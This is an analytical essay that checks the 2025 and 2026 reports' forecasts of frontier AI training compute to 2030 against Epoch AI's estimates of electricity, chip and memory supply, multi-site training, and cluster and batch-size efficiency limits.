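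*AI in 2030* fills the largest gap in the earlier study by treating investment as one of the main inputs. The chips for a leading training run in 2030 would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of current US GDP. AI companies' revenue had been tripling each year, and would pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 if that continued. *AI in 2030* also relies more on synthetic data, which the 2024 study had left out of its estimates. It expects models that learn by solving problems to generate much of their own training material.

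The new report also contains numbers that make the fastest forecasts look doubtful. It projects that the total computing capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3x a year, much more slowly than training runs. According to Epoch this is possible because a single frontier run used only about 2.5% of installed capacity in 2025. But five years of growth at 2.3x is a 64-fold increase. For a run 1,000 times larger, the share would have to rise to

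2.5% × 1,000 / 64 ≈ 39%

which is at the very top of the 10% to 40% that the 2024 study considered realistic for one company. For the 2026 Report's 3,000-fold increase, the share would be about 117%, more than all the chips in the world.

Developers could get around part of this by training for longer or using their chips more efficiently. Chip supply may also grow faster than Epoch projected, as it did in 2025, when the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled. At that rate, a 3,000-fold increase would take about 31% of capacity. Whether the 2026 Report's main forecast is physically possible therefore depends on chip supply continuing to grow faster than *AI in 2030* assumed, longer training runs, or some of both.

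### How much it matters that one group did the work

The usual worry about relying on one group is bias. Epoch's staff might find growth easier to believe in because they study it, and Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models, commissioned the second report. Nothing in either work shows that bias affected the numbers. A more practical problem is that an ordinary mistake could go unnoticed if the people who made an estimate also described it for governments.

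Epoch AI published its methods in unusual detail, including the code and inputs of the 2024 model, which lets outsiders find mistakes. There seems to be at least one. Epoch gives a correlation of +0.5 between growth in data centre power and the length of training runs, on the grounds that developers will train for longer if power is scarce. But the correlation should then be negative, because slow growth in power would go with long runs. The same applies to growth in chip production. If the signs in the published table match those in the code, the model too often combines plentiful supply with long runs and scarce supply with short ones. This would make the ranges for electricity and chips somewhat too wide, but would probably have little effect on the middle of each range.

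Review by other experts is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The reviewers of the 2025 Report included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and RAND, and some of them must know more than Epoch about the cost and size of training runs. But the document was very long, and they can't have checked every figure. The Report cites three sources for its statement that shortages sometimes delay chip components. One is about sign language datasets, another is about cutting carbon emissions from Chinese data centres, and only the third, a *New York Times* article, is about a chip shortage. If reviewers missed this, they may well have missed subtler errors in how the writers summarised a simulation.

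The best defence of relying on Epoch is probably the lack of alternatives. The companies that know most about future training runs keep their plans largely secret, and the 2025 Report cites no other analysis that covers all four limits. Epoch also took many of its inputs from elsewhere, including utilities in Virginia, Goldman Sachs and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis. It has published less optimistic work too. Erdil, who wrote the article on moving data in runs beyond 10²⁸ FLOP, also co-wrote the 2030 study, which describes runs 20 times that size as feasible.

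Outsiders can still test parts of the analysis. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey cited by the 2026 Report, the median expert forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. American power stations produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, and 7.4% of that is about 35 gigawatts. Epoch's central estimate in 2024 was that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts of capacity for AI. A developer that could use 26% of the 35 gigawatts for a single training run would have about 9 gigawatts, more than the 6 that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need. The experts may have known Epoch's work, so their answer may not be entirely independent, but it suggests that Epoch's estimate for electricity, the limit Epoch expected growth to reach first, was not unusually optimistic.

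## Whether there will be enough electricity

The largest training runs of 2025 each drew 100 to 150 megawatts (MW), according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI. That is roughly the demand of 100,000 American homes. If the trend continues, the largest runs of 2030 would each draw several gigawatts (GW), more than any single factory or smelter uses today. That is only about 1% of average US generation, but it is a large amount for one company, which has to get the power to its chips, at sites it controls, by a certain date.

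### From FLOP to gigawatts

The size of a run does not fix its power demand, because a developer can do the same calculations quickly on many chips or slowly on few. The demand also depends on the chips and the time available:

power = training compute / (run time × chip speed × utilisation) × power per chip

Epoch judged a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP likely feasible by 2030. Completing it in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, would require 2.3 × 10²² FLOP per second. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ at 40% utilisation, so the developer would need about 58 million H100s.

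An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts (kW). EPRI estimates that the rest of the server roughly doubles this to 1.4 kW, which gives a total of about 80 GW. Cooling and power conversion add another 10% to 30%. Epoch AI's figure of 1.7 kW per H100 includes all of these and brings the total to 98 GW, a fifth of average American generation.

Epoch AI started its own calculation from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained in 2024 on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, with about 27 MW of installed power. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch expected three changes to limit its power demand. Chips do about 28% more computation per watt each year, or about four times as much as the H100 by 2030. Switching from 16-bit to less precise 8-bit numbers could double the computation per watt. And if runs keep getting 20% longer each year, they will last three times as long by 2030. Together these changes reduce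 the power demand by a factor of 24, so it grows about 200-fold, to 6 GW.

The same savings bring the H100 example down to nearly the same figure.

| Assumption added at each step | At 1.4 kW per H100 | At 1.7 kW per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100s, 16-bit numbers, 100 days | 81 GW | 98 GW |
| Chips four times as efficient | 20 GW | 25 GW |
| 8-bit numbers | 10 GW | 12 GW |
| 216 days instead of 100 | 4.7 GW | 5.7 GW |

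The last step, lengthening the training run, lets the developer use fewer chips and a smaller grid connection, but it does not save energy. A run at 12 GW for 100 days and one at 5.7 GW for 216 days both use about 30 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Some of these savings are less certain than others. The improvement in chip efficiency continues a long trend, and Nvidia's B200 kept pace by doing 62% more computation per watt than the H100 of two years earlier. The gain from switching to 8-bit numbers can happen only once, and EPRI doubts that developers will get all of it, since lower precision can make training less effective. Without this gain, the run would need about 11 GW. Longer runs require companies to wait when they are trying to release models before their competitors. If runs stayed at 100 days and there were no gain from 8-bit numbers, the demand would be about 25 GW.

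### The estimates for the largest run in 2030

The 2025 Report expected the largest runs of 2030 to need 1 to 5 GW, the same range that Epoch had given for the supply at a single campus. The Report's own growth figures point to a higher number. Its list of recent trends has the energy used by chips during training growing 3x a year. At that rate, the 27 MW of 2024 would become

27 MW × 3⁶ ≈ 20 GW

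by 2030, four times the top of the range.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because the 3x figure is for energy and the range is for power. (Dividing compute growth of 4x by the Report's 1.3x for hardware efficiency gives about 3x.) If runs get longer, power grows more slowly than energy. The length of notable training runs has grown by 26% a year since 2010. If that continued, power would grow 2.4x a year and reach 4.9 GW in 2030, just inside the range. But run length would have grown from 72 days in 2024 to 288 days, just over Epoch's nine-month maximum. The bottom of the range, 1 GW, is much harder to defend, because a developer on trend would have to train one model for nearly four years at that power, or for two years if 8-bit numbers halved the demand.

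The 2026 Report replaced the range with 4 to 16 GW. It took the new figures from a short article in which Epoch AI summarised the white paper with EPRI. The method is simple:

power growth = compute growth / (growth in run length × growth in chip efficiency)

In the past, training compute grew 4x a year, energy efficiency 1.26x and the length of runs 1.4x. Dividing the first rate by the other two gives power growth of 2.27x a year, close to the 2.2x that Epoch measured for the largest runs. For the years to 2030, EPRI assumed that compute would grow 3.6x to 4.9x a year, efficiency would improve 33% to 52% a year and runs would lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year. It then sampled thousands of combinations from these ranges. The central estimate was that power would grow 2.6x a year, with an 80% interval of 2.2x to 2.9x, from about 100 MW in early 2025.

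The forecast is higher than the past trend mainly because the researchers expected training runs to lengthen more slowly. The forecast assumes that developers would then build bigger clusters, but the researchers acknowledged that developers might instead accept slower growth in compute.

The power forecast depends on the date as much as the compute forecasts did. Growth of 2.2x to 2.9x a year from 100 MW reaches 4 to 16 GW after about 4.7 years, so that range fits the start of 2030. By the end of 2030, the same growth would give about 9 to 46 GW.

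EPRI's range also assumes slower growth in compute than the 2026 Report's main text, with a central rate of 4.2x a year rather than 5x. At 5x, with the same assumptions about chips and run length, power would grow 2.7x to 3.4x a year and reach roughly 11 to 32 GW by the start of 2030. The 2026 Report concludes that American efforts to expand supply are likely to be enough for runs "on the scale of 10 GW", and that energy will therefore probably not hold back scaling this decade. Ten gigawatts would cover the centre of EPRI's forecast for the start of 2030, about 9 GW, but not its upper half or the power needed for 5x growth.

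The white paper offers little support for the Report's confidence about supply. It forecasts demand, and EPRI wrote that it was unclear whether 10 GW training runs would be feasible by 2030, even for a developer that spread them over several regions. Epoch AI repeated the warning in its summary, especially for the upper end of the range, but the Report used the numbers without the warning.

### The trend in AI supercomputers

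Another way to estimate future demand is to extrapolate from the supercomputers already built. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Each system was on a single campus, contained chips suited to AI training, and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its day. The researchers then fitted trends to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

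| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit FLOP per second) | 2.5x | 2.4x to 2.7x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.8x |
| Performance per chip | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| Performance per watt | 1.34x | 1.25x to 1.43x |
| Power requirement | 2.0x | 1.6x to 2.2x |

In early 2019, the leading machine that needed the most power was Summit, a US government supercomputer that used 13 MW. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 MW. If the trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would have two million chips and need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce. Pilz and colleagues thought industry could probably supply the chips and the money, but they expected power to be the main constraint.

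A machine of that kind would be about the right size for the training run Epoch considered. It could perform up to 2 × 10²² FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 216 days, or 3 × 10²⁹ if 8-bit numbers doubled its speed.

However, a company with a 9 GW machine would not necessarily use all of it for one training run. From 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned systems had about ten times the performance that the largest known training runs required. Companies also use these machines to run experiments, train smaller models and serve users. A company in a hurry can still devote most of a machine to one run, and xAI seems to have trained Grok 3 on all or nearly all of Colossus as it was at the time.

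The data also have large gaps. Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. Where owners had not published a power figure, the researchers estimated it from the number and type of chips. The regression uses only 57 systems, so a few missing large ones could shift the trend. Three of the four authors also worked at Epoch AI, so although the study provides a check on Epoch's method by starting from machines instead of models, it is not independent of Epoch.

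### Gigawatt sites and new power stations

Both editions cited large sites as evidence that there would be enough power. The 2025 Report mentioned a data centre with a 960 MW supply that a computing company had recently bought. This appears to be Amazon's campus beside a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In August 2024, Epoch AI noted that two utilities were contesting the arrangement and wanted to limit Amazon to 300 MW, because they thought the company was avoiding its share of grid costs.

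By 2025 there were more and larger plans. The table combines the plans described by EPRI and by Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*

| Site | Status in 2025 | Planned size |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, Colossus, Memphis | 350 MW built | 1.5 GW |
| OpenAI, Stargate, Abilene (Texas) | 240 MW built | 1.2 GW |
| Crusoe and Tallgrass, Wyoming | Under construction | 1.8 GW, designed to allow 10 GW |
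| Meta, Louisiana | Planned | Over 2 GW |
| Amazon, for Anthropic | Planned | About 2 GW |

For comparison, two of the world's largest aluminium smelters use 1.2 and 1.6 GW. The planned sites would match or exceed them, but a 6 GW run would need about three of the largest planned sites. The head of NextEra, the biggest American utility, said in 2024 that some places in the country could take a 1 GW data centre but that finding one for 5 GW would be difficult. Northern Virginia, the largest cluster of data centres in the United States, had nearly 300 of them with a combined capacity of 5 GW. Epoch AI expected the area to reach about 10 GW by 2030, so a 6 GW run there would take more than half of the region's capacity.

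Cost is unlikely to prevent developers from building more power stations. Epoch AI estimated that paying for new gas plants and their fuel would add about 20% to what a developer spends on H100s. By 2030 the extra cost would be closer to 40%, because chips are getting cheaper faster than they are getting more efficient. A dollar would buy eight times as much computing speed, but each unit of speed would need a quarter as much power, so each dollar spent on chips would require twice as much. The extra cost is large but not prohibitive for a company already spending tens of billions of dollars on chips. The United States has also built power stations as quickly as this would require before, adding 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

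Time is the harder problem. Epoch AI estimated that a gas or solar plant takes under two years to build, which assumes that the developer can get turbines and other equipment without a long wait. Transformers alone can take two years to arrive. New transmission lines typically take about ten years, and new power stations had recently waited an average of five years for permission to connect to the grid. Large users of electricity also have to queue, and according to Epoch AI, requests to connect 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process. A developer who applied in the autumn of 2026 and waited that long would be connected in the spring of 2031.

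Companies have got around the queue by generating power on site. Gas generators supplied the first stage of Colossus, for example. But running several gigawatts this way would require something like a major new pipeline, and in 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Utilities also have reason to be careful about building lines and power stations for a single enormous customer. If that customer goes bankrupt or loses interest in AI, the utility may be left with equipment that nobody else needs. Even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances, so a 10 GW campus could not rely on a single line.

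### Training one model at many sites

A developer that cannot get 6 or 10 GW at one site can try to get it across several. The 2026 Report's statement about runs of 10 GW depends on this possibility and cites Epoch's article on decentralised training.

The usual method is data parallelism. The developer puts a full copy of the model at each site and, in each training step, gives each site part of the batch of text. Each site uses its part to calculate how the model's parameters should change, a result called the gradient. The sites then exchange and combine their gradients so that all copies of the model change in the same way. Only the gradients have to travel between sites, while the much heavier traffic between neighbouring chips stays inside each building.

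In Epoch AI's example, the sites stand next to 23 gas power stations in the eastern United States. Each station has 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity because it runs mainly at peak demand. A 4,800 km fibre-optic ring connects the sites. Together, the stations provide 10 GW, enough for 3.7 million Nvidia chips of the 2025 generation, which could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days at 30% utilisation. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token, and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens.

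Whether this works depends on how long the sites spend exchanging gradients compared with how long they spend calculating. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, training takes about 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch wanted the exchange to add no more than 5%, which allows about a quarter of a second. Light needs 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. The rest of the time goes on sending the data. At 16 bits per parameter, a gradient for the whole model is 72 trillion × 16 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 1.15 petabits. Over a link of 6 petabits per second this takes

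1.15 / 6 ≈ 0.19 seconds

and the total is about 0.22 seconds, just within the limit.

Six petabits per second is thirty times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but providing it would add little to the cost of the project. Epoch AI estimated $290 million for laying the fibre and $120 million for switches, compared with about $90 billion for the data centres and $150 billion for the servers. The required speed is near the bottom of the range of 4 to 20 petabits per second that Epoch's 2024 study had expected to be achievable by 2030.

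The conclusion depends most on the assumed batch size, because larger batches stop helping at some point. Epoch extrapolated its figure of 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller experiments, and it is about 17 times the largest batch that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. If developers had to stay at DeepSeek's size, each step would take less than 0.3 seconds, and a 0.22-second exchange could lengthen the run by up to 80%. Faster links would shorten the exchange, but not below the 24 milliseconds that the signal needs for the trip. A pure pre-training run is the worst case, however. In reinforcement learning, which has been using a growing share of compute, copies of a model can write and check answers at different sites without constantly exchanging gradients.

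The run in this example would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is a hundred times the compute used to train Grok 4 but only a quarter of 2 × 10²⁹. Running the same sites for 216 days would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁹. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ with 10 GW, the developer would also need chips nearly twice as efficient, which would take about two and a half years if efficiency improves by 28% a year. That should be possible before 2030, so the article supports the claim that growth of 4x a year can continue, provided developers can get the 10 GW. Epoch AI used the 23 power stations to show that spare capacity exists, but thought it unlikely that these particular stations could supply so much of it.

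Companies already train some models across multiple sites. Google trained its Gemini models across several data centres in different metropolitan areas, and Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. Microsoft and Google are connecting sites of around a gigawatt each, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). None of these efforts has come close to 10 GW over 23 sites. More sites mean more connections that can fail during a run, more complicated software, and permits from every state that the fibre crosses. Epoch expects companies to build the largest single campuses they can and to spread a run across sites only when they have no better option.

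### One run and the national supply

The reports switch between the power that one training run needs and the electricity that all AI uses, and a reader could easily take figures for one as evidence about the other. For example, both editions use a comparison from the International Energy Agency (IEA) between AI's worldwide electricity consumption and that of Austria or Finland, which is not evidence about whether one developer can get 6 GW.

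According to more recent IEA figures, which EPRI cites, AI used about 15% of data centre electricity in 2024. That is 62 TWh out of 415 TWh, or an average of 7 GW. The 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run in the example above would use about 30 TWh, roughly half of what AI data centres used worldwide in 2024. The United States accounted for about 45% of all data centre consumption, and probably for a larger share of AI consumption.

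EPRI estimated that AI data centres in the United States had about 5 GW of capacity in 2025 and could have more than 50 GW by 2030. Projections based on chip production, company spending and industry forecasts gave broadly similar results, though all assumed that the country would keep half of the world's AI capacity. Fifty gigawatts is about 4% of American generating capacity.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests nearly the same figure. It forecast that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030, or about 35 GW on average. Capacity has to be larger than average use because data centres do not draw their full power all the time. If AI servers average 70% of full power, as EPRI assumes, 35 GW of use corresponds to 50 GW of capacity. All American data centres together used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023, and most of that was not for AI.

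The grid may meet much of this demand without many new power stations, because it is built to meet demand on the hottest afternoons and coldest evenings and has spare capacity for most of the year. Norris and colleagues, whose work Epoch AI cites, found that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres that agreed to cut their demand for about 22 hours a year. A training run can slow down for a few hours with little harm, but the owner of the chips has to accept some delay, and the utility has to trust that the cut will happen when it is needed.

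At the 26% share that Epoch assumed for a single run, 50 GW of capacity would provide 13 GW, twice what a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs. Epoch's central estimate in 2024 implied that the best-placed developer would have about 10 GW for AI in 2030, but OpenAI forecasts that it will pass that level in 2027. Much of this power will go to serving users, and companies often miss such targets, but even if OpenAI were two years late, it would still have about 10 GW by 2030.

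Growth at 5x a year would produce the 2026 Report's 3,000-fold increase and lead to a training run about 7.5 times the size of the one Epoch examined. With the same chips and run length, it would need about 45 GW, or about 36 GW if extended to nine months. One developer would have to use most of the AI capacity that EPRI projected for the entire United States.

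## Whether enough chips can be made and connected

A developer with enough electricity for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would still have to get the chips and make them work together. A six-month run using 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation would need about 16 million H100-equivalents. In mid-2024, analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year.

### From wafer to finished chip

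Chip production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines in a fabrication plant, or fab, print many copies of a circuit onto the wafer, and the manufacturer cuts it into pieces called dies. TSMC does this for Nvidia, and one wafer yields about 28 working H100 dies.

The dies need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking several memory chips so that data can flow out through many connections at once. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) calculate that even with HBM, an H100 can multiply and add about 300 pairs of numbers in the time it takes to read one byte. With slower memory, it would spend most of its time waiting for data.

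The third step is advanced packaging, which joins the die and several HBM stacks on a shared base. Nvidia mainly uses TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process. The finished packages go into servers.

Both full editions state that a fab takes three to five years to build. A fab started in February 2026, when the latest edition came out, would open between early 2029 and early 2031, so most of the chips for a training run in 2030 will have to come from fabs that already exist or are under construction. Packaging capacity can expand faster. For example, TSMC planned to raise its CoWoS capacity from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 a month in December 2024.

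### The shortages of 2024 and 2026

In 2024, packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited the output of AI chips. TSMC could print enough dies, because two million H100s needed only about 71,000 wafers, or 5% of what it could make in a year with the relevant process. Epoch AI thought AI chips could eventually take up most of TSMC's advanced production, much as Apple bought about 90% of the output of TSMC's newest process in 2023.

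Packaging was hard to expand because new lines need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers, but TSMC planned to increase capacity by 60% a year through 2026. HBM makers had already sold nearly all their output until 2026. They were on course to produce two to three times as much in 2024 as in 2023, but largely by converting production lines for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers and phones.

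By 2026, memory had become the clearest shortage. In March, SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won told reporters that the supply of memory wafers was more than 20% below demand and that adding wafers takes at least four to five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. SK Group controls SK Hynix, which makes about 57% of the world's HBM. SK Hynix expected to finish a new HBM packaging plant at the end of 2027, and new capacity from its competitors Samsung and Micron was due in 2028.

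SK Hynix repeated the forecast in October 2026. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that the company had just earned a record $78.3 billion in a quarter. Customers had signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (Evertiq, 2026). A memory maker has an interest in predicting a long shortage, because worried customers accept higher prices and longer contracts. The contracts are better evidence than the forecast because the buyers have made commitments.

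However, supply can still grow quickly during a shortage. The total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips had grown 4.1x a year, according to a March 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. So far, other buyers have borne much of the cost, because memory makers have favoured HBM, which earns them their highest margins, over ordinary DRAM. The research firm Gartner expected higher memory prices to help reduce PC shipments by about 10% in 2026. AI companies can keep outbidding PC and phone makers for a while, but each year there is less ordinary memory production left to convert to HBM.

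### How Epoch calculated the largest possible run

The reports' figure for chips comes from the Epoch 2030 study. In simplified form, its calculation is

largest run = world stock of chips × share available for one run × speed per chip × utilisation × run time

Epoch first projected how many AI dies TSMC would make. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year. Epoch assumed that higher prices would account for part of this, and that the number of chips would grow about 35% a year. A similar forecast from Nvidia's competitor AMD implied about 60%. Based on these forecasts and the expansion plans for packaging and HBM, Epoch estimated that die production would grow 30% to 100% a year. It also assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Multiplying the two gives growth of 1.9x to 2.9x a year in the computing capacity that factories add. This may be slightly too high, since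 some newer chips are faster partly because they contain two dies, and the estimate of die production already counts both.

Adding up production over the years gave a world stock of chips able to perform between 2 × 10³⁰ and 4 × 10³¹ FLOP a year. Both full editions quote a range of 10% to 40%, but that is the share of data centre chips that a single laboratory owns. An appendix to the study gives 16% to 40% for the share available to one training run, around the central estimate of 26%.

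In the central case, a developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents for training, which implies a world stock of about 385 million. With 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and a run of about 130 days (11.2 million seconds), the result is

10⁸ × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (1.12 × 10⁷) ≈ 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Epoch's range of 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP corresponds to 20 million to 400 million chips. If TSMC used all its advanced capacity for AI chips until 2030, the range would be about ten times higher.

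The 2025 and 2026 Reports take this to mean that chip supply would allow 100,000 times GPT-4's compute, or 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is ten times the increase they say the trend requires, but more than twice Epoch's central estimate. If Epoch's results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale on each side of the centre, chip supply has roughly a one in four chance of allowing 100,000 times GPT-4's compute and a four in five chance of allowing 10,000 times. The evidence therefore supports the reports' conclusion about growth of 4x a year better than it supports their figure of 100,000 times. Growth of 5x a year would reach 78,000 times GPT-4's compute, which would use up most of the tenfold margin and exceed Epoch's central estimate.

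### Supply and shares since the study

The supply of AI chips has grown faster than Epoch AI projected. Total capacity has increased by about 3.3x a year since 2022, according to Epoch, whereas the study's central case implies a little over 2x a year. In March 2026, the world's AI chips had a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, equal to that of about 21 million H100s at 3.35 terabytes per second each. Applying growth of 3.3x a year to Epoch's estimate for the start of 2024 gives the equivalent of 16 to 38 million H100s at the end of 2025. Bandwidth and computing speed do not rise exactly together, but the two estimates are close enough to use 21 million as a rough figure for the current stock.

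The laboratories' shares of the world's AI chips look smaller than the study assumed. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would be about 8% of the world stock, just below the study's range of 10% to 40%. The gap partly reflects the difference between owning chips and using them, because OpenAI rents most of its computing capacity. Epoch AI found that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of global AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That is an average of 14% each, more than OpenAI's share, and Google had the most. But these companies also use their chips for advertising, search and cloud customers.

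The next table shows what this means for the start of 2030. It starts from 21 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and keeps the study's assumptions about precision, utilisation and run length. The third column uses the study's 26% share. The fourth uses 6.4%, the share a company with 8% of the world stock would use if it put 80% of its chips into one run.

| Growth of world stock per year | World stock (H100-equivalents) | Largest run with 26% | Largest run with 6.4% |
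|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 340 million | 8 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 2.5x | 820 million | 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 3.3x | 2.5 billion | 6 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 1.4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

If training compute grew 4x a year from Grok 4, a training run at the start of 2030 would use about 2.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁹ if it grew 5x a year. If the world stock grew 2.5x a year, a company with OpenAI's current share could keep up with the slower trend but not the faster one. It would fall behind the slower trend only if the memory shortage reduced growth in the world stock to about 2x a year. Even with 2x growth, a company that reached a 26% share could follow either trend.

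These results imply larger runs for a given share of chips than the calculation based on *AI in 2030*, in which a run 1,000 times larger than those of 2025 needed 39% of the world's chips. They differ partly because the table includes the rapid growth in supply during 2025 and assumes that developers fully double their compute by using 8-bit numbers. Without that doubling, every run in the table would be half as large.

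### Growing faster than total supply

A company's training compute can grow faster than the world's because the company can take a larger share of the total. It can also shift chips from experiments to its largest run, or let the run last longer. Leaving those two possibilities aside,

growth of the company's compute = growth of world supply × growth of the company's share.

If the world stock grows 2.5x a year and a company wants to grow 4x a year, its share has to rise by a factor of 1.6 every year. Starting at 8%, it would reach 33%, the share Epoch's study estimated for Google, after about three years. If the company grew 5x a year, its share would double annually and reach that level in about two years. If the world stock instead grew 3.3x a year, a company growing 4x a year would take more than seven years to reach it.

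Epoch AI expects the same sequence for the leading laboratories. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world total because their revenue and funding let them take chips that would otherwise have gone to others. Within a few years, their share may be so large that their growth depends mainly on how many chips the industry can make. Factories would then have to expand faster, although annual spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion. The number of companies that can grow this way at once is also limited, since four laboratories could not each have 33% of the world's chips. A trend that one leader can sustain may therefore be out of reach for its competitors.

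### Why large clusters lose efficiency

Chips that work on the same model have to exchange data constantly. Besides data parallelism, developers divide the work using tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations within each layer, and pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers on different chips. Models that use only part of their parameters for each token also allow expert parallelism, in which different chips hold different parts of a layer. Large runs combine these methods because each becomes inefficient on its own.

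Most of the work in training consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes M × N × K multiplications and additions, but the chip has to move only MK + KN + MN numbers. The amount of data per calculation is therefore

(MK + KN + MN) / MNK = 1/M + 1/N + 1/K.

When matrices are small, a chip takes longer to move the data than to multiply them. On an H100, with 8-bit numbers and all three dimensions equal, the two times match when each dimension is about 900. If a developer spreads the same multiplication over eight times as many chips by halving each dimension, each chip does an eighth of the calculations it did before but still moves a quarter of the data. The connections between chips create a similar problem.

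Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a training run over a cluster. They defined the limit of efficient scaling as the point at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can achieve. They found limits for three-month runs of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and sparse models, which use only some of them.

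| Hardware | Dense model (FLOP) | Sparse model (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, delays ten times shorter | 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| H100, fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| H100, both improvements | 5 × 10³¹ | 10³² |

The newer H100 reaches its limit earlier than the A100. An H100 server calculates about three times as fast as an A100 server, but its network connection is only twice as fast, so its chips spend more time waiting for data. Faster chips alone will therefore not solve the problem.

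The limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is about 1,000 times GPT-4's compute and a tenth of the run that Epoch judged likely feasible by 2030. A developer can exceed the limit, but its chips will be used less efficiently. When network speed is the constraint, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, ten times the limit, would then need 22 to 32 times as many chips, rather than the ten times needed at full efficiency. In their formula, the limit also rises with the square of the run time, because a longer run allows a larger model, and a larger model can keep more chips busy. Training for nine months instead of three would raise the limit to about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

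The estimate could also be too optimistic because it assumes that chips never fail, whereas a cluster of millions would have constant failures. The researchers call this manageable, but it would further reduce efficiency.

### How far larger batches help

Another way to give each chip more work is to enlarge the batch. Each batch gives an estimate of how the model's parameters should change. More text makes this estimate less noisy, but past some point the reduction in noise helps little.

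The reason can be written down for a single update of size ε. Moving in the estimated direction lowers the loss by gε, where g depends on how steep the loss is. But the slope changes along the way, and some of the movement is in the wrong direction because of noise. Together these raise the loss by ½ε²(c + s/b), where c measures the curvature, s the noise and b the number of tokens in the batch. The best update size is ε = g/(c + s/b), and it lowers the loss by

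ΔL = ΔL(max) / (1 + B/b), with ΔL(max) = g²/2c and B = s/c.

OpenAI researchers conjectured this form in 2018. Here b is the batch size and B is the critical batch size. If b is much smaller than B, doubling the batch nearly doubles the progress from each update, so the run needs about half as many updates and processes about the same amount of text. If b is much larger than B, doubling the batch adds almost nothing to the progress from each update. The number of updates needed is proportional to 1 + B/b, and the amount of text processed is proportional to b + B.

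| Batch size | Updates needed, relative to the minimum | Text processed, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of B | 11 | 1.1 |
| Equal to B | 2 | 2 |
| Ten times B | 1.1 | 11 |

At ten times the critical batch size, the developer processes 5.5 times as much text as at the critical size but still needs more than half as many updates.

The critical batch size rises as models get better. A good model makes fewer errors, so it takes more text to learn how to correct the ones that remain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture on this basis that the critical batch size grows with about the sixth root of training compute. A run with 10,000 times more compute could then use batches about five times larger. Under the Chinchilla rule, it would train on 100 times more text, so the model would need about 20 times as many updates in the same number of months.

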